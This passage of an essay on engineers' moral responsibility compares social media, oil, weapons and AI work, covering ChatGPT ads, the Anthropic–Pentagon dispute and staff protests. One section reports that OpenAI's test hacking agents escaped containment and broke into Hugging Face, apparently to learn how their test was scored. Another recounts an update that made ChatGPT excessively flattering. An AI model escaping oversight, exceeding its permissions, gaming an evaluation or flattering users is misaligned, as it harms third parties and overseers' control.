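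The doctrine seems to favour the reservoir engineer over the missile designer, because her company would be delighted if burning oil did not warm the planet, whereas a missile that damaged nothing would be a failure. But the traditional doctrine forbids intending the death of *innocent* people. Aquinas allowed soldiers, who act with public authority, to intend to kill the enemy. A guidance engineer who means her missile to destroy enemy launchers therefore does not break the rule, and nobody seems to have intended the deaths of the children in Minab. An engineer who designed a weapon to terrorise civilians would break it.

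So for most weapons, the doctrine puts the two engineers in much the same position. Each foresees that innocent people may die, and must show that the purpose is important enough and that she has done what she can to reduce the harm.

The feed developer's position is more awkward. Monge and Hsieh (2020), in *Recovering the Logic of Double Effect for Business*, use this kind of reasoning to explain what is exploitative about payday lending. The reasoning might be that a lender who makes most of his money from people who cannot repay on time needs them to get into trouble. A social media company does not need a fourteen-year-old to dislike her body, so that harm is a side effect. But it does need her to keep scrolling, and if she scrolls for longer than she wants to, her compulsive use looks more like a means of making money.

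Philosophers call the difficulty of separating a means from the harm that comes with it the problem of closeness. Warren Quinn tried to solve it by arguing that harm needs a stronger justification when it falls on people whom someone has deliberately involved in a plan because their involvement serves it. By this standard, the feed developer needs a stronger justification than the reservoir engineer for the same amount of harm, because the social media company wants the girl's attention, while the oil company has no use for a farm labourer in Niger. This seems right about how each company treats people, but it is a poor guide to which company does more damage.

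### Harm that nobody tried to avoid

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people misinterpret the doctrine when they treat not intending a harm as enough to excuse it. A doctor who gives a patient a lethal dose of morphine for kidney stones cannot excuse himself by saying he only wanted to relieve the pain, because the pain was not serious enough to justify the risk of death.

Bomann-Larsen and Wiggen apply the doctrine to companies and treat this point as the most important. On their account, a company is responsible for every side effect it could have foreseen. It is to blame if it could have prevented the harm but did not, or made only a token effort. Bomann-Larsen adds that outsiders can rarely see what somebody intends, so a costly effort to reduce the harm is the best evidence that it was unintended.

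Facebook fell short of this standard in 2020, when it refused to limit long chains of reshares more widely if doing so would materially reduce interactions. Walzer thinks people must accept that kind of loss, and it might have been small, since the healthier rankings that Stray and colleagues tested barely reduced the time people spent on Facebook.

Oil companies can seal leaks and stop flaring, but most of the harm comes from burning the oil, which the engineer can defend only by claiming that people need it enough. At Bressler's central rate, a hypothetical field of 200 million barrels would cause roughly 80 times as many deaths as the Minab strike. If that is even nearly right, it would be strange to consider the oil engineer's work less serious than the missile designer's just because nobody intended the deaths.

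Some philosophers doubt that intention affects what people may do. McMahan (2009) writes that moral philosophers largely accepted the doctrine of double effect until about forty years earlier, and that the consensus has since dissolved. Scanlon, in *Intention and Permissibility*, says he knows of no satisfying explanation of why it should matter whether a harm is intended or only foreseen. He also gives a counterexample. Most people think it permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a side track where it will hit one. Diverting it still seems permissible if the side track loops back, so that the trolley would kill the five if the one person's body didn't stop it, even though saving the five now depends on hitting the one.

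Scanlon's alternative separates whether an act is permissible from what it means and from how much blame the person deserves. Wołk (2025), in *Thomas M. Scanlon's Critique of the Doctrine of Double Effect*, thinks this is a workable replacement for the doctrine, though he suggests Scanlon may underrate its practical usefulness. On Scanlon's approach, an engineer who enjoys the thought of enemy deaths has a worse attitude than a colleague who regrets them, but both may be equally entitled to build the missile.

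Defenders of the distinction reply that people have a closer relation to what they intend than to what they only foresee. *Intention, Character, and Double Effect* argues that choices also change the person who makes them, as a first ride on a roller coaster makes the next one less frightening. Someone who spends twenty years making warheads deadlier may well get used to it, but she also has to look at what the warheads do, because her test reports describe it. A reservoir engineer can work for twenty years without having to think about a death from heat, which may be no better for the engineer's character.

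Ordinary judgements about intention are not very reliable either. In a 2003 experiment by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, a company chairman approves a profitable programme and says he doesn't care that it will harm the environment. Most people said he harmed it intentionally. When the programme would instead help the environment and he cared just as little, most said he did not help it intentionally. *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?* (2010) reports that people rarely call a harmful side effect intentional when they can choose from more descriptions. So when critics say that developers deliberately made children ill, they may only mean that the developers acted very wrongly. The charge that the developers knew about a risk and did nothing about it is easier to prove and nearly as serious.

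### Who agreed to the risk

An adult who joins Instagram has agreed to something, even without reading the terms, but a child cannot agree in the same way. A parent can agree for her only if he knows the risks. Even Arturo Béjar, who had worked at Facebook for years, did not foresee what would happen to his daughter on Instagram. Parents outside the company knew less, and Instagram's research on teenage girls did not become public until 2021.

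Drivers agree to buy petrol, but most of the people harmed by climate change have not consented to that harm. Many could not have, because they had not been born when the fuel was burned. Some people in future generations would probably accept the harm in exchange for the roads, medicines and wealth they inherit that oil helped to produce, but those who inherit most of the wealth are unlikely to be those who suffer most from the heat.

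Just war theorists usually argue that soldiers may be attacked because they threaten others. They don't usually rely on the claim that soldiers have agreed to the risk of being shot, because this is roughly true of volunteers but not of conscripts, who do much of the fighting in many wars. If the argument from threat works, the missile designer does not need the enemy soldiers' consent.

Civilians under attack have neither agreed to the risk nor threatened anybody. Voters in the attacking country may have approved the war, but they were approving a risk to other people. The laws of war give civilians some protection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the customary rules require armed forces to take all feasible precautions and to warn civilians of an attack where circumstances permit.

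### Who can say no

Of the three products, only weapons are covered by a treaty that requires governments to check new designs in advance. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to decide whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances.

According to the International Committee of the Red Cross factsheet *Legal Review of New Weapons*, reviewers first check whether a treaty or customary rule bans the weapon outright. Treaties ban chemical weapons, for example, and ban anti-personnel mines for the states that have joined. Reviewers then apply general rules, such as the ban on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or cannot be aimed at a military target. They can approve the weapon, stop the project, demand changes or restrict how the armed forces use it.

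The system is weaker than this suggests. More than 170 states are party to the protocol, but *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) cites a 2019 count in which fewer than 20 were known to carry out reviews. The United States is not a party but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Governments also usually keep the results secret, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how thorough the reviews are.

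Reviewers also have a narrow task. The ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006) explains that a state has to consider only a weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. Davis sets a higher standard for engineers, who he thinks should design against any misuse they can foresee. Reviewers don't decide whether a particular war is just either, so an accurate missile with a conventional warhead should pass review whichever country builds it.

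Governments have other ways to control weapons. They write the specifications, pay for development and usually decide whether a company may sell abroad. Under the Arms Trade Treaty, which came into force in 2014, a member state must refuse an export if it knows that the buyer would use the weapons for genocide or for attacks directed against civilians. The United States and Russia have not ratified it.

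Social media companies faced nothing comparable when Facebook changed its ranking formula in January 2018, and the company could alter the feeds of some two billion people without anyone's permission. The European Union has since passed the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services, including risks to children, every year and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The platforms write these assessments themselves, but independent auditors and the European Commission check them.

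Oil companies have needed permits for much longer, but the officials who issue them have often left out most of the harm. In 2019 Surrey County Council, in southern England, allowed a company to expand oil production at Horse Hill after an environmental assessment that covered only emissions from the site itself. In June 2024 the UK Supreme Court ruled by three to two that the permission was unlawful because the council should also have considered the emissions from burning the oil. A reservoir engineer who relied on such a permit was relying on officials who hadn't considered the main source of harm.

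### What the state's approval excuses

Some engineers defend weapons work by saying they are "just doing their job," according to Karwat (2019) in *Engineering for the People*. He objects that this moves the moral burden from the people who design a weapon to the people who order and pay for it. He once overheard a graduating student say that they did not really want to build missiles but had a lot of student debt, so they would try to build missiles that killed only their intended targets.

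The student's plan deserves some credit, because it amounts to a promise to minimise side effects. But it leaves the choice of targets to other people, and in Minab that choice went wrong. The question is how far an engineer may trust the people who make it.

Engineers have good reasons to leave some decisions to the state. An engineer cannot read secret intelligence, and she has no more right than any other citizen to overrule an elected government on defence. If every designer insisted on judging every operation, a country could hardly defend itself. When lawyers have carefully reviewed a weapon and she has no reason to doubt them, she can fairly rely on their view that it is lawful.

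But the review also relies on the engineer. Buchan notes that the lawyers need not be technical experts, so they have to work closely with people who understand the test results. An engineer who hides a bad result or overstates a weapon's accuracy cannot use the approval as an excuse. The approval also doesn't answer questions that the reviewers never considered, such as who will buy the weapon.

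An export licence can give engineers little assurance that a weapon will be used lawfully. British companies supplied aircraft and bombs to Saudi Arabia, which had been bombing Yemen since 2015. In June 2019 the Court of Appeal in London ruled that the government had licensed these sales unlawfully, because it had not assessed whether earlier Saudi air strikes had broken the laws of war. The government made the assessment, called the possible violations isolated incidents, and resumed licensing in July 2020. Until the ruling, an engineer working on the aircraft could say that the government had checked the sales, but the ruling showed that the check had left out something essential. The government's keenness to sell also made the new licences a weaker reason for confidence.

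A state's approval is an even weaker guide for engineers when the state itself acts unjustly. Russia is party to Additional Protocol I, and its Kh-101 cruise missile could pass an honest Article 36 review because it can hit a target precisely with a conventional warhead. Russia has fired these missiles at Ukraine since 2022 in a war of aggression. An engineer who improves the missile's guidance has the Russian state's full approval, but that approval doesn't help her decide whether she should do the work, because the same government chose the war.

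Approval should count for more if the body that gives it is independent, has considered the harm in question and sometimes refuses. A licensing board that turns down unsafe bridges comes close to meeting these conditions, but a defence ministry reviewing its own missile in secret does not, even if its lawyers are conscientious. Bomann-Larsen and Wiggen similarly argue that a company that merely obeys the law in both Norway and Nigeria may do great harm in Nigeria, where the law protects people less well.

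Even good approval mainly affects blame. The engineer must still explain what she did and report any fault she discovers later. If she learned that officers were using old target data, she would have to say so even if the missile was licensed.

### The three industries compared

| | Social media feeds | Oil | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To hold attention; most harm is a side effect, though compulsive use may be a means | To supply energy and materials; the harm is a side effect | To destroy and kill, or to threaten to; harm to civilians is usually a side effect |
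| Foreseeability | Low for the early designers; from about 2019, clear warnings about some teenagers | Good evidence for ordinary engineers since 1988–1995 | Certain that it can kill, but often unclear whom and in which war |
| Consent | Adult users, with limited information; not children or outsiders | Buyers, but not most of the people harmed | Some voters and volunteer soldiers; not civilians under attack |
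| Public control | Almost none before launch until recently | Permits, which often ignored emissions from burning | Reviews and licences, often secret and issued by an interested government |
| Reversibility | Companies can change a ranking in a day, but not undo an illness or a death | Much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries | Deaths are final; states can destroy weapons, but designs remain |

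Because weapons are meant to harm, a weapons designer can never say she did not know her product could kill, so she needs a justification from the first day. This doesn't show that her work is worse than an oil engineer's, because both must meet the conditions of the doctrine of double effect. Purpose also affects what an engineer can fix, since a developer can make a social media feed less harmful and still have a working feed, while a missile that cannot hurt anyone is useless.

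In 1975, the three industries differed greatly in how foreseeable their harms were, but the differences are now small. Someone who takes a job in any of them today can learn what its critics say in an afternoon. The remaining uncertainty is about how much harm social media feeds do and, for weapons, about future wars.

Consent separates social media from fossil fuels and weapons. Most people at risk from a feed chose to use it, even if not very freely, but hardly any of the people who die from warming or bombing chose to take that risk. This counts in favour of designing feeds for adults, but not for children.

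Public control of weapons counts in their designers' favour only if the designers work for a state that conducts serious reviews and fights defensible wars. Many designers do not work for such a state.

Oil fares worst on reversibility. The United States destroyed the last of its declared chemical weapons in 2023, but nobody can remove a century of carbon dioxide emissions from the air. Reversibility also counts against a developer of social media feeds who leaves a known problem in place, because her product is the easiest of the three to change.

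An engineer who improves air defences for a country under attack may have a better moral case than one who plans a new oil field, even though only the first works on a weapon. The comparison would be different if the weapon were a landmine, or if the government buying it had started the war.

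## What the earlier cases show about AI engineers

People compare AI engineers with all three groups. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2026, thinks the company is repeating Facebook's mistakes. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has described the fossil fuel industry as a kind of badly designed machine that pursues profit while harming everyone else, and fears AI could do the same on a larger scale. Karp and Zamiska compare AI with the atomic bomb and want engineers to build it for their country.

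The comparisons suggest different verdicts, because the first designers of social media feeds knew much less about the harm their work could cause than oil engineers in the late 1990s or any weapons designer did.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

On 9 February 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and Hitzig resigned the same day, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). She had spent two years helping to shape how the company built and priced its models. She explained her decision in a New York Times essay, which DT Next reprinted.

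Hitzig doesn't think advertisements are wrong in themselves, since AI is expensive to run. She worries that people have told ChatGPT about their illnesses, marriages and religious doubts, partly because they believed it had nothing to sell them. She expects the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's rules but thinks the income will give the company strong reasons to break them later. Facebook once promised its users control over their data and a vote on policy changes. It dropped the votes, and American regulators found that it had made private information public through privacy changes it had presented as giving users more control.

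The Canadian internet policy clinic CIPPIC similarly argues that advertisers become a second group of customers with more money than the users, so developers start shaping users to suit advertisers instead of improving the tool for users.

OpenAI's answer is the rules it published in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). It promises that advertisements will not influence answers and that it will never sell users' data to advertisers, and it says it does not "optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". It also promises to keep advertisements away from subjects such as mental health and from accounts it believes belong to children. OpenAI reports in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that by March it had seen no effect on its measures of users' trust, and that by August it had extended the advertisements to the United Kingdom, Japan and other countries.

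These rules leave room for much of what Hitzig fears. She cites reports that OpenAI tries to increase the number of people who use ChatGPT each day, probably by making it more flattering. That would be consistent with not maximising time spent, because a person who opens the app for five minutes every morning adds a daily user but very few minutes. OpenAI also already uses people's past chats to help choose which advertisements they see, unless they turn this off, although advertisers never see the chats.

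Chatbot developers today know much more than the feed's first designers did, because they can learn from Facebook's history and from a failure in their own industry. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter people excessively. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and later said this had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers said before the launch that the model felt slightly off, but trials with a small share of users looked good, so OpenAI released the update. It withdrew it within days. A developer who now tunes a chatbot on users' approval and checks nothing else would be careless in the same way as the feed developer who counted only comments.

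The developer also contributes more directly to any harm in one respect, because its own model writes the chatbot's replies, while strangers write the posts in a social media feed. It is less certain how much harm the replies do. Psychiatrists have described patients whose delusions grew during long conversations with chatbots, but individual cases cannot show how often this happens or whether the patients would have become ill anyway.

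Some plaintiffs have already sued individuals as well as the company. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, and ten employees listed as John Does because the family did not know their names.

A single developer could not carry out most of Hitzig's remedies. She suggests that businesses which use AI in place of paid staff should subsidise free access for everyone else. She also proposes a board with binding authority over the use of conversations for advertising, and a cooperative to hold users' data on their behalf. These remedies fit Green's argument that the business model matters more than the designer's conscience. A developer can still ask how raising a particular metric affects the people who use the chatbot most.

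### Companies that warn about their own products

In January 2025 the safety researcher Steven Adler announced that he had left OpenAI and called the race to build human-level AI a very risky gamble. Fortune (2025) described his departure as part of an exodus of safety researchers from the company. At about the same time, Russell pointed out that even the chief executives in the race say that whoever wins may well cause human extinction.

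In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Their companies have continued to build more powerful models. Exxon also understood the danger of its product and kept selling it, but most of its public statements encouraged doubt about that danger.

An AI engineer has a weaker excuse of ignorance than an engineer on an oil rig in 1982, who could say that nobody had told her about global warming. The science on AI's risks is much less settled, but the AI engineer's employer publishes warnings about them on its website.

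An AI engineer does learn less from the warnings. Exxon's scientists could predict the warming accurately, but nobody has a comparable model of AI, and experts' estimates of the chance of a catastrophe range from well under 1% to more than half. She knows that there is a risk, but not how large it is or whether her own work adds to it. People can't blame her for a catastrophe that hasn't happened, but if no sensible person would take this risk, they can blame her for helping to take it. They can also ask her to explain why she thinks the risk is reasonable.

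Publishing the warnings also gives the companies some protection. Climate lawsuits mostly accuse oil companies of deception, and it is harder to accuse a company of hiding a danger that it describes at length. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the American television programme *60 Minutes* in November 2025 that a company that kept quiet could end up like the cigarette or opioid makers, who knew about the dangers and didn't talk about them. But hiding the dangers was only part of what was wrong with selling cigarettes.

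The companies' main reply repeats the replaceability argument. They say somebody will build powerful AI anyway, so careful developers should be at the front. Anthropic describes its own strategy as a bet of this kind.

The argument that a careful company makes the AI race safer by joining it can be correct, but only if the company is more careful than its rivals and doesn't speed up the race by much. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% if a careless company wins and 6% if a careful one does. If a careful company joins and has a one-in-three chance of winning, the overall risk falls from 10% to about 8.7%. But if its arrival also makes every company hurry, adding two percentage points to the risk whoever wins, the overall risk rises to about 10.7%, which is worse than if it had stayed out. These figures are invented and the real ones are unknown, so the argument depends on the judgement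 of people who have a great deal of money at stake.

The industry's history is a reason for doubt. In 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if someone was going to build human-level AI, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, and they co-founded OpenAI that year. In 2021 several senior staff who had left OpenAI because they disagreed with its direction founded Anthropic. Each time, people worried about a leading company responded by creating another competitor. Anthropic's research and published safety policies may have improved its rivals' behaviour. But an engineer who joins a company because it is careful should have some idea of what would persuade her that it has stopped being careful.

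### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's warnings became evidence against it after its agents, AI models that act on their own through software tools, attacked another company. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could hack. According to KQED, the company told the models to hack but did not tell them to leave the test environment or break into anyone else's servers. The agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. The evaluation organisation METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored.

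On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI had removed the protections it builds into its public models, ignored or missed signs over several weeks that agents were escaping, and learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. It also says that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices at issue.

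OpenAI told Boone that the suit seems to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. It also pointed to the technical reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since. The complaint about selective enforcement may be fair, but it makes foreseeability easier to prove, because OpenAI can hardly claim it could not foresee a problem that every major lab has identified.

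The defendants are OpenAI's foundation, its operating company and "Does 1–100", placeholders that let the state add people or firms it cannot yet name. The complaint names no engineer or executive as a defendant. But at the press conference, Bonta refused to let anyone pass the blame to machines and said that "the people who create and operate these machines" must accept responsibility, according to Wells (2026) in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*.

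Florida took a different approach in its June 2026 suit over ChatGPT, suing five OpenAI entities and Altman personally, according to PPC Land. The Florida Attorney General alleges that Altman and the company put speed ahead of users' safety and ignored repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company. A federal judge dismissed similar claims against Mark Zuckerberg because his control of his company was not enough to make him liable, so Florida will probably need evidence that Altman made particular decisions himself.

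The engineers clearly meet one of the usual conditions for blame, causal contribution, because between them they built the test environment, removed the protections and decided how closely to monitor the agents. Their competence, which is normally taken for granted, is less clear. According to the complaint, these models do not behave predictably, so if competence means being able to direct what one is doing, nobody at OpenAI was fully competent. That is a poor excuse for people who knew they lacked this control, because they could have disconnected the test from the internet.

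Some employees knew more than others. An engineer who built the test environment and had good reason to think it was sealed made a mistake, perhaps a blameless one, since the field has no settled standard of care for containing AI agents. Colleagues who saw the early signs of escape and did not report them would be much more to blame, and so would managers who received reports and carried on. The complaint doesn't say who these people were, and a court could find the company liable without finding out.

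### Anthropic and the Pentagon

AI engineers were already working for the armed forces when the best-known dispute over the terms of that work began. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's rules allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive hacking, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human decision.

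In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not these two. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable" but that he had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a risk to the military supply chain, which would cut it off from defence work, or invoke a Cold War law to force it to provide its services. Amodei publicly replied that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. On 27 February, more than an hour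 before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that night. It said the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, although OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes. The clause on weapons applied only where law or Pentagon policy already required human control, and the Pentagon can rewrite its policy. After criticism, including from its staff, OpenAI added a more explicit ban on domestic surveillance within days. Altman conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

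The courts have since disagreed about Anthropic. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it, though the Pentagon could still choose another supplier. In September an appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon, by two votes to one, over a separate designation made under a different law. According to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, the majority thought the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing work the military considered authorised. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company has asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision puts firms at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon. On 20 November Morse (2026),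 in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argued that the full court would probably rehear the case.

Anthropic's refusal did not rule out either use of AI, because the Pentagon had other suppliers. But it probably helped get some limits into OpenAI's contract, since Altman had to explain publicly why his company was accepting what Anthropic had refused. It also brought both issues into public debate, as Google's quieter withdrawal from Project Maven in 2018 had done to a smaller extent.

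The two limits would not have covered everything a weapons engineer might worry about. The Washington Post reported in March 2026 that the version of Maven used in the war with Iran included Claude. Officers approved the targets, so this was not autonomous warfare. According to preliminary findings, outdated coordinates, not AI, caused the strike on the school in Minab. But the strike shows that human approval is a limited safeguard when officers work quickly from bad data.

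By Fichtelberg's standards, an engineer at either company should ask whom her employer supplies and for what. Forge would hold her responsible for particular deaths only if she had reason to believe the model would be used in that conflict. Staff at both companies had reason to believe this after the press reports of early 2026. They contributed much less directly than a guidance designer does, because a model that helps an officer sort through intelligence is one of many steps between the data and the missile strike.

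### What staff have done

AI staff have protested more often, and more publicly, than oil engineers did. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a promise never to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. The company dropped the practice after journalists reported it. That June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies for a right to warn the public about risks without retaliation. Kokotajlo estimated in August 2024 that the number of OpenAI staff working on long-term AI safety had fallen from about 30 to 16. The people most worried about the company's direction left, as Hirschman would have predicted, and fewer remained to complain.

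In February 2026, several people publicly left AI companies in the same week. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented ‘Archive of Human Candor’ Is Dangerous* contrasts Hitzig's specific warning with a vaguer one from the departing head of Anthropic's safeguards research. Specific warnings are more useful to colleagues, who can check whether the advertising rules have changed but can do little with a general warning of danger.

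Later that month, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their leaders to refuse the same two uses that Anthropic had refused. They said the Pentagon was trying to make each company afraid that the others would give in. This was a sensible attempt to solve the problem of replaceability, because Anthropic's refusal would have mattered far more if no other company had been ready to take its place. The attempt failed within days at OpenAI. In March Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on robotics hardware, resigned over the Pentagon deal, saying that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation had deserved more deliberation. Google accepted "any lawful purpose" in April.

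Signatures are a poor guide to what most staff think. Roughly one in twenty Google employees signed the 2018 petition, and roughly one in 200 signed the 2026 letter against the company's Pentagon deal, when the workforce was much larger. The lower share could mean that opinion has shifted, but it could equally mean that people are more afraid of losing their jobs.

Two well-known surveys asked about military work more systematically, but both predate ChatGPT. Baobao Zhang and her colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. The researchers overwhelmingly opposed colleagues working on lethal autonomous weapons but were much less opposed to work on military logistics. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, surveyed 160 AI professionals in the United States and found that most were positive or neutral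 about working on Pentagon-funded projects. These results are compatible, since most people distinguish between kinds of military work, as Anthropic did. But 160 people cannot represent the industry, and opinions may have changed a good deal since 2019.

### Who can speak safely

Some AI employees now have specific legal protection when they report dangers. A Californian law that took effect in January 2026 bars developers of the most powerful models from retaliating against certain employees who report a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or violations of this law. The largest developers must also set up an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. Since August 2026, the European Union's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of its AI Act.

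The Californian law protects staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out many engineers who train models or build products. It defines a catastrophic risk as, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in a single incident, so Hitzig's concern about advertising would not qualify. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and the European act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes, so neither law offers much protection to an engineer who objects to a Pentagon contract.

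Older Californian law is broader in that it protects almost any employee who reports to the authorities what she reasonably believes to be a breach of the law. An engineer at OpenAI who had noticed agents getting into other companies' computers could probably have relied on it, whatever her job title. This weakens the excuse of someone who noticed and kept quiet, though a lawsuit over retaliation takes years and she would need another job in the meantime.

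Staff warnings can also become evidence. California's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees on the "meaningful risk" that rapid progress will lead to a catastrophic loss of control.

### One model with many uses

All three comparisons fit AI badly in one respect, because an AI model has no fixed use. Missiles are made to destroy things and petrol is made to be burned, but the same Claude model can explain fractions to a child, write advertising copy and summarise intercepted messages. Forge condemns weapons design because a weapon's primary purpose is to kill. His argument doesn't apply to a general-purpose model, although it may apply to a version adapted for choosing targets.

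An AI engineer can know that her employer has a military contract or sells advertisements even if she cannot list every use of her work in advance. Improving a model's reasoning improves everything people do with it, so she may seem not to meet the knowledge condition for responsibility. Engineers have long tended to take the question no further. Giles argues in *Engineering Gaze Case Study* that their training teaches them to model the choices users will make but not to notice their own.

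The people who decide which uses to allow bear more responsibility than those who make the model more capable. Anthropic's limits on surveillance and weapons existed only in the contract. The company could not enforce them through the software or see how the Pentagon used the model. The obvious engineering remedy is to train the model to refuse prohibited uses, like Galliott's guided weapon that aborts a strike on a hospital. But the appeals court in Washington treated the possibility that Anthropic might do this as a reason to exclude the company. So the government wants officials to keep deciding how the model is used, which is reasonable in a democracy if they are accountable. An engineer who relies on their judgement should check how well it works, as she would with an export licence.

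### Refusing when software can write the code

AI engineers have unusual power to refuse because there are few of them and companies compete to hire them. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned, and he was back within five days. No group of engineers in this report's other industries has forced a decision on an employer so quickly. The OpenAI employees used this power to restore a chief executive who was about to make many of them richer. No group of comparable size has yet demanded a limit on military use or slower development.

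AI engineers' power may not last, because AI models now write most of the code at the leading companies and do a growing share of the research. When an engineer resigns, colleagues using these models may be able to cover much of her work. That makes it more likely that her post is effectively filled, and it reduces the difference between what she would have done and what her substitute does.

Under the formula for a refusal, the scarce chemist could prevent about 30 deaths by refusing. If good software cut the chance that her post stayed empty from 30% to 5%, and made any substitute only 5% less effective than her instead of 20%, her refusal would prevent about seven. An AI engineer in a similar position would lose about three quarters of her influence from the same changes.

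But automation increases her responsibility while she stays. An engineer who directs fifty coding agents contributes far more to what the company builds than one who types the code herself. She will also understand less of the code, because she cannot read everything the agents write. If she approves it anyway, she is in much the same position as Jack Gillum, whose seal was on the drawings for the Hyatt Regency walkways although he had not checked the connections. An AI company could at least require a named person to approve each test that gives agents a way onto the internet.

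Staff who want binding limits on what their employer sells, or to whom, are therefore probably in a better position to demand them now than they will be in a few years. They would also do better to make the demand jointly with staff at rival companies, and before their employer signs the contract.
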